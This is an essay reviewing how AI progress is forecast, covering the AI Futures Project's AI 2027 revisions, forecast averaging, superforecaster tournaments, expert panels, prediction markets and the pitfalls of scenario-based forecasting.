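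The most detailed public criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. Among other things, it challenged the model's assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a date that hardly depends on how capable today's systems are. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that a system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible, the doublings must eventually speed up.

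In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of only 25 minutes at 80% success, while the curve on the published *AI 2027* graph reached four hours by the end of the year. The team later admitted that it had drawn the curve incorrectly. Progress in 2025 was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104% as fast as a central run of the model predicted.

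That comparison comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work. They estimated that overall measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo used their judgment and averaged by category instead. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion.

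The project's current AI Futures Model is closer to a compute model. It estimates how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. The model originally based this requirement on METR's time horizons, so someone had to decide what horizon was long enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Together with new data and a faster estimated trend, this moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

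Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the team added two other ways to set the requirement, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

#### The November forecast

A larger revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than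 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

The team then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing what to study | July or September 2027 |
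| Extending the growing research speedup from each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The methods broadly agree but are not independent, because several depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the new forecast's most influential input the way they could check Cotra's figure for algorithms.

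The AI Futures Project does not follow Gruetzemacher's framework, because its members make most of the judgments themselves and *AI 2027* is a single story instead of a map. Still, the project shows that a team can combine these kinds of evidence and revise the result several times a year. It is unclear whether combining them made the forecasts more accurate, because the team has not compared its forecasts with those from a simpler method on the same questions. In the February grading, the extrapolated time horizon was one of the most accurate predictions, while AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule. By November, the team's estimate of that contribution was ahead of schedule.

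## Forecasting with markets, expert panels and superforecasters

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on the judgment of a few people. Judgmental aggregation instead combines many people's estimates into one, by averaging, weighting or market trading. Simple mathematics shows when this should work, and forecasters can now check that against several years of results on AI.

### When averaging helps

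Suppose that n people forecast the same date. Each person's error consists of a bias b that everyone shares and an individual part with variance s². If r is the correlation between any two people's individual errors, the expected squared error of the average forecast is

b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

Adding people reduces only the second term, which can't fall below s²r when r is positive. The shared bias stays the same.

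For example, if b is 6 years and s is 8 years, one person's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 10 years. Averaging ten people's forecasts reduces it to 6.5 years if their errors are independent, but only to 8.4 years if r is 0.5. Averaging a thousand forecasts with the same r would reduce it to 8.2 years.

The same reasoning applies to combining methods. If one method gives a date 20 years too early and another gives a date 10 years too late, their average is 5 years too early, which is closer than either. If the dates are 20 and 10 years too early, the average is 15 years too early, which is worse than the better forecast. A second method therefore helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Someone who can't tell which method is better may still prefer the average, because its squared error is never larger than the mean of the two squared errors.

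The formula also assumes that everyone is equally skilled. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines probability forecasts, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

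### Gains in other fields

In a 2001 review, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong collected 30 comparisons between a simple average of several forecasts and the individual forecasts. Averaging reduced error by a mean of 12.5% relative to a typical forecast in the group, not the best one. The reductions ranged from 3% to 24% across the comparisons.

Andreas Graefe, Armstrong and two colleagues later tested something closer to Gruetzemacher's proposal. For the six American presidential elections from 1992 to 2012, they averaged forecasts from polls, experts, statistical models and a betting market. Averaging reduced the error by 16% to 59% compared with a typical individual forecast, and the combined forecast was on average more accurate than any of the four methods alone. The gains were largest when the forecasts used different methods and data, and when uncertainty was high.

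A 2023 review by Xiaoqian Wang and colleagues, covering more than 50 years of research, also supports combining forecasts. It discusses the long-standing puzzle of why a simple average often does as well as carefully estimated weights. Part of the explanation is that weights estimated from a short record are unreliable. Hardly any AI forecasters have a long record, which is a reason for them to keep their weights simple.

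This is good evidence for combining methods in general. But elections recur on known dates, and forecasters can check each method against many past results, which they can't do for the arrival of transformative AI.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast AI progress and various threats to humanity, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the organisers scored the forecasts on these in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

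Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
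| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Giving the groups equal weight would have produced about 17%, which is better than the superforecasters' average but worse than the experts', because both were too low. The participants weren't cautious about every technology, though. Both groups expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture more than 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did.

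Across all scored questions, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these simple rules partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the result weakens the case for paying a large panel to forecast a quantity that already has a good data series. A more direct test of the 2019 proposal would average the panel's forecast with the extrapolated trend and score the average as well.

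A later group did better on AI. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts of what would happen by the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most researchers.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
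| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

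The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, but the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extrapolated the earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a system that wins hacking contests might also be dangerous. Many people did extrapolate a trend for revenue, expecting it to grow two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. More attention to trends would probably have improved the Cybench forecast, but it would not have fixed the revenue forecast.

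The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel, called LEAP, since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The panel has already underestimated AI progress by far on some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

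Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most panelists expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% success, on METR's measure, by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

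Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the misses are not independent. Faster progress since 2024 would make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all too low, so ten such misses are much weaker evidence of bad judgment than ten unrelated ones. The misses still show that a large, mixed panel can share a bias.

Todd's account of the errors also shows a drawback of averaging. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or return to its earlier rate. Todd's forecasts often lay about halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. When two accounts conflict and one is right, a forecast midway between them avoids the worst error but is sure to be wrong.

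### Short-range accuracy and long-range dates

Predicting AI systems' test scores for next year is a different task from predicting when transformative AI will arrive. The Metaculus community's median date for general AI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus dates moved sharply even for questions that also require the AI to have skill with robots.

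Forecasters should respond to new evidence, so a change of 37 years in about six years is not necessarily a failure. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. Someone who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now. Each year without general AI rules out the earliest dates, which on its own would push the median slightly later. The large move toward earlier dates therefore means that the 2020 forecasts were biased, that later progress was surprising even given the evidence at the time, or both. The history of one question can't show which explanation is right, but in any case, having many participants did not prevent the error.

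AI researchers have made similar mistakes. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

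Short-range records haven't so far shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The results so far can't settle that disagreement, because the two groups were equally accurate in the short run. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. One person may expect a later date because they expect slower progress on tests, and another because they think the same scores reveal less about real work.

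The same caution applies to distillation mapping. A good record on the nearer technologies would make the inputs more credible, but the experts could still have drawn the wrong links.

### The five-year limit

Gruetzemacher's claim that superforecasters do no better than a coin toss beyond five years is stronger than the research behind it supports. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a long study in which political experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Tetlock and colleagues identified superforecasters later, in tournaments where most questions lasted less than a year, so those tournaments could not have shown how accurate superforecasters are beyond five years.

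Tetlock and three colleagues have since scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders. How far ahead people can forecast seems to depend a good deal on the subject. But the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects where change is rare, unlike AI.

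The 2022 tournament will provide a more relevant test when its next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Delphi studies and prediction markets

The 2019 paper also argued that prediction markets do better on short, straightforward problems, while Delphi studies do better on a wider range, including very uncertain ones. It relied on a comparison by Kesten Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) that made mostly practical arguments. A market needs many traders and a clear outcome that determines who gets paid, while a Delphi panel can discuss almost any question and give reasons.

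In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Graefe and Armstrong, 227 people worked in different kinds of group to estimate the answers to ten factual questions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between Delphi groups, markets and ordinary meetings. Delphi groups did better than meetings on two questions and worse on none, while markets did better than meetings on none and worse on three. This slightly favours Delphi, but the questions had known answers, so the experiment did not test forecasting directly.

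In a larger experiment with real forecasts, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities directly, on 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for excessive caution. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, which supports the idea that markets are weaker when the outcome is far away. The teams were not Delphi panels, though, since members could talk openly.

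A long wait for the payout also distorts prices. Suppose a contract will pay one dollar in 14 years if general AI exists by then, and the true probability is 50%. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 29 cents for it, unless the market pays interest on the money. Reading that price as a probability would greatly understate how likely traders think the event is.

Markets and similar platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A team using the 2019 framework could reasonably take short-range forecasts from a market and put vaguer questions to a Delphi panel, although the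 experiments don't show that Delphi studies are accurate about technologies decades away.

### The trouble with adding scenarios

The main experimental objection to putting scenarios into a forecast comes from *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked experts to judge the chances of several possible futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then had them imagine in detail how each might come about. This raised their probabilities, which then added up to more than 100% even though exactly one of the futures had to happen. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible.

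Detail can make a story more convincing even though each added detail makes it less likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. One group estimated the probability of the break alone, and another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone.

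Distillation mapping is vulnerable to this problem because experts consider scenarios before they judge dates and links. A facilitator can make the probabilities of competing scenarios add up to 100%, but that doesn't correct for an expert having spent an hour imagining one route and a minute on another. It would be safer to collect some forecasts before anyone sees the scenarios, then check whether the experts' later revisions improve accuracy.

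The expert panel's first report revealed another difficulty in attaching a probability to a scenario. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of events, but the report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the physicist titotal, shows why these differ. An expert might think rapid progress 40% likely and expect nearly all the panelists to agree on whichever scenario occurs. That expert's best single guess for the share choosing "rapid" could be close to zero. The organisers corrected the report, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

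In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting tournaments. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, then look for events in the next year or two that would be more likely under one scenario than another. They turn these events into questions with clear outcomes for forecasters to answer, and update the scenarios' probabilities as the results come in.

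Suppose planners give a rapid-progress scenario a 30% chance. They think a certain milestone has an 80% chance of happening by next year under rapid progress, but only a 30% chance otherwise. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises the scenario's probability to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.21), or about 53%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 11%. The forecasters' short-range accuracy helps only if the planners are right about how strongly the milestone depends on the scenario, and estimating that still takes the kind of judgment that distillation mapping requires.

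Tetlock and colleagues also proposed full-inference-cycle tournaments, which reward people for asking useful questions and giving good explanations as well as for accurate forecasts. This addresses a weakness of ordinary tournaments, where participants can score well on questions of little use to a planner. Full-inference-cycle tournaments would require far more questions than a human panel can comfortably answer.

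AI could provide much of that labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its standard test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. These ask how likely one event would be if another happened. Planners need the answers to connect milestones to scenarios, but conditional questions are harder to score because nobody learns whether the forecast was right if the condition never occurs.
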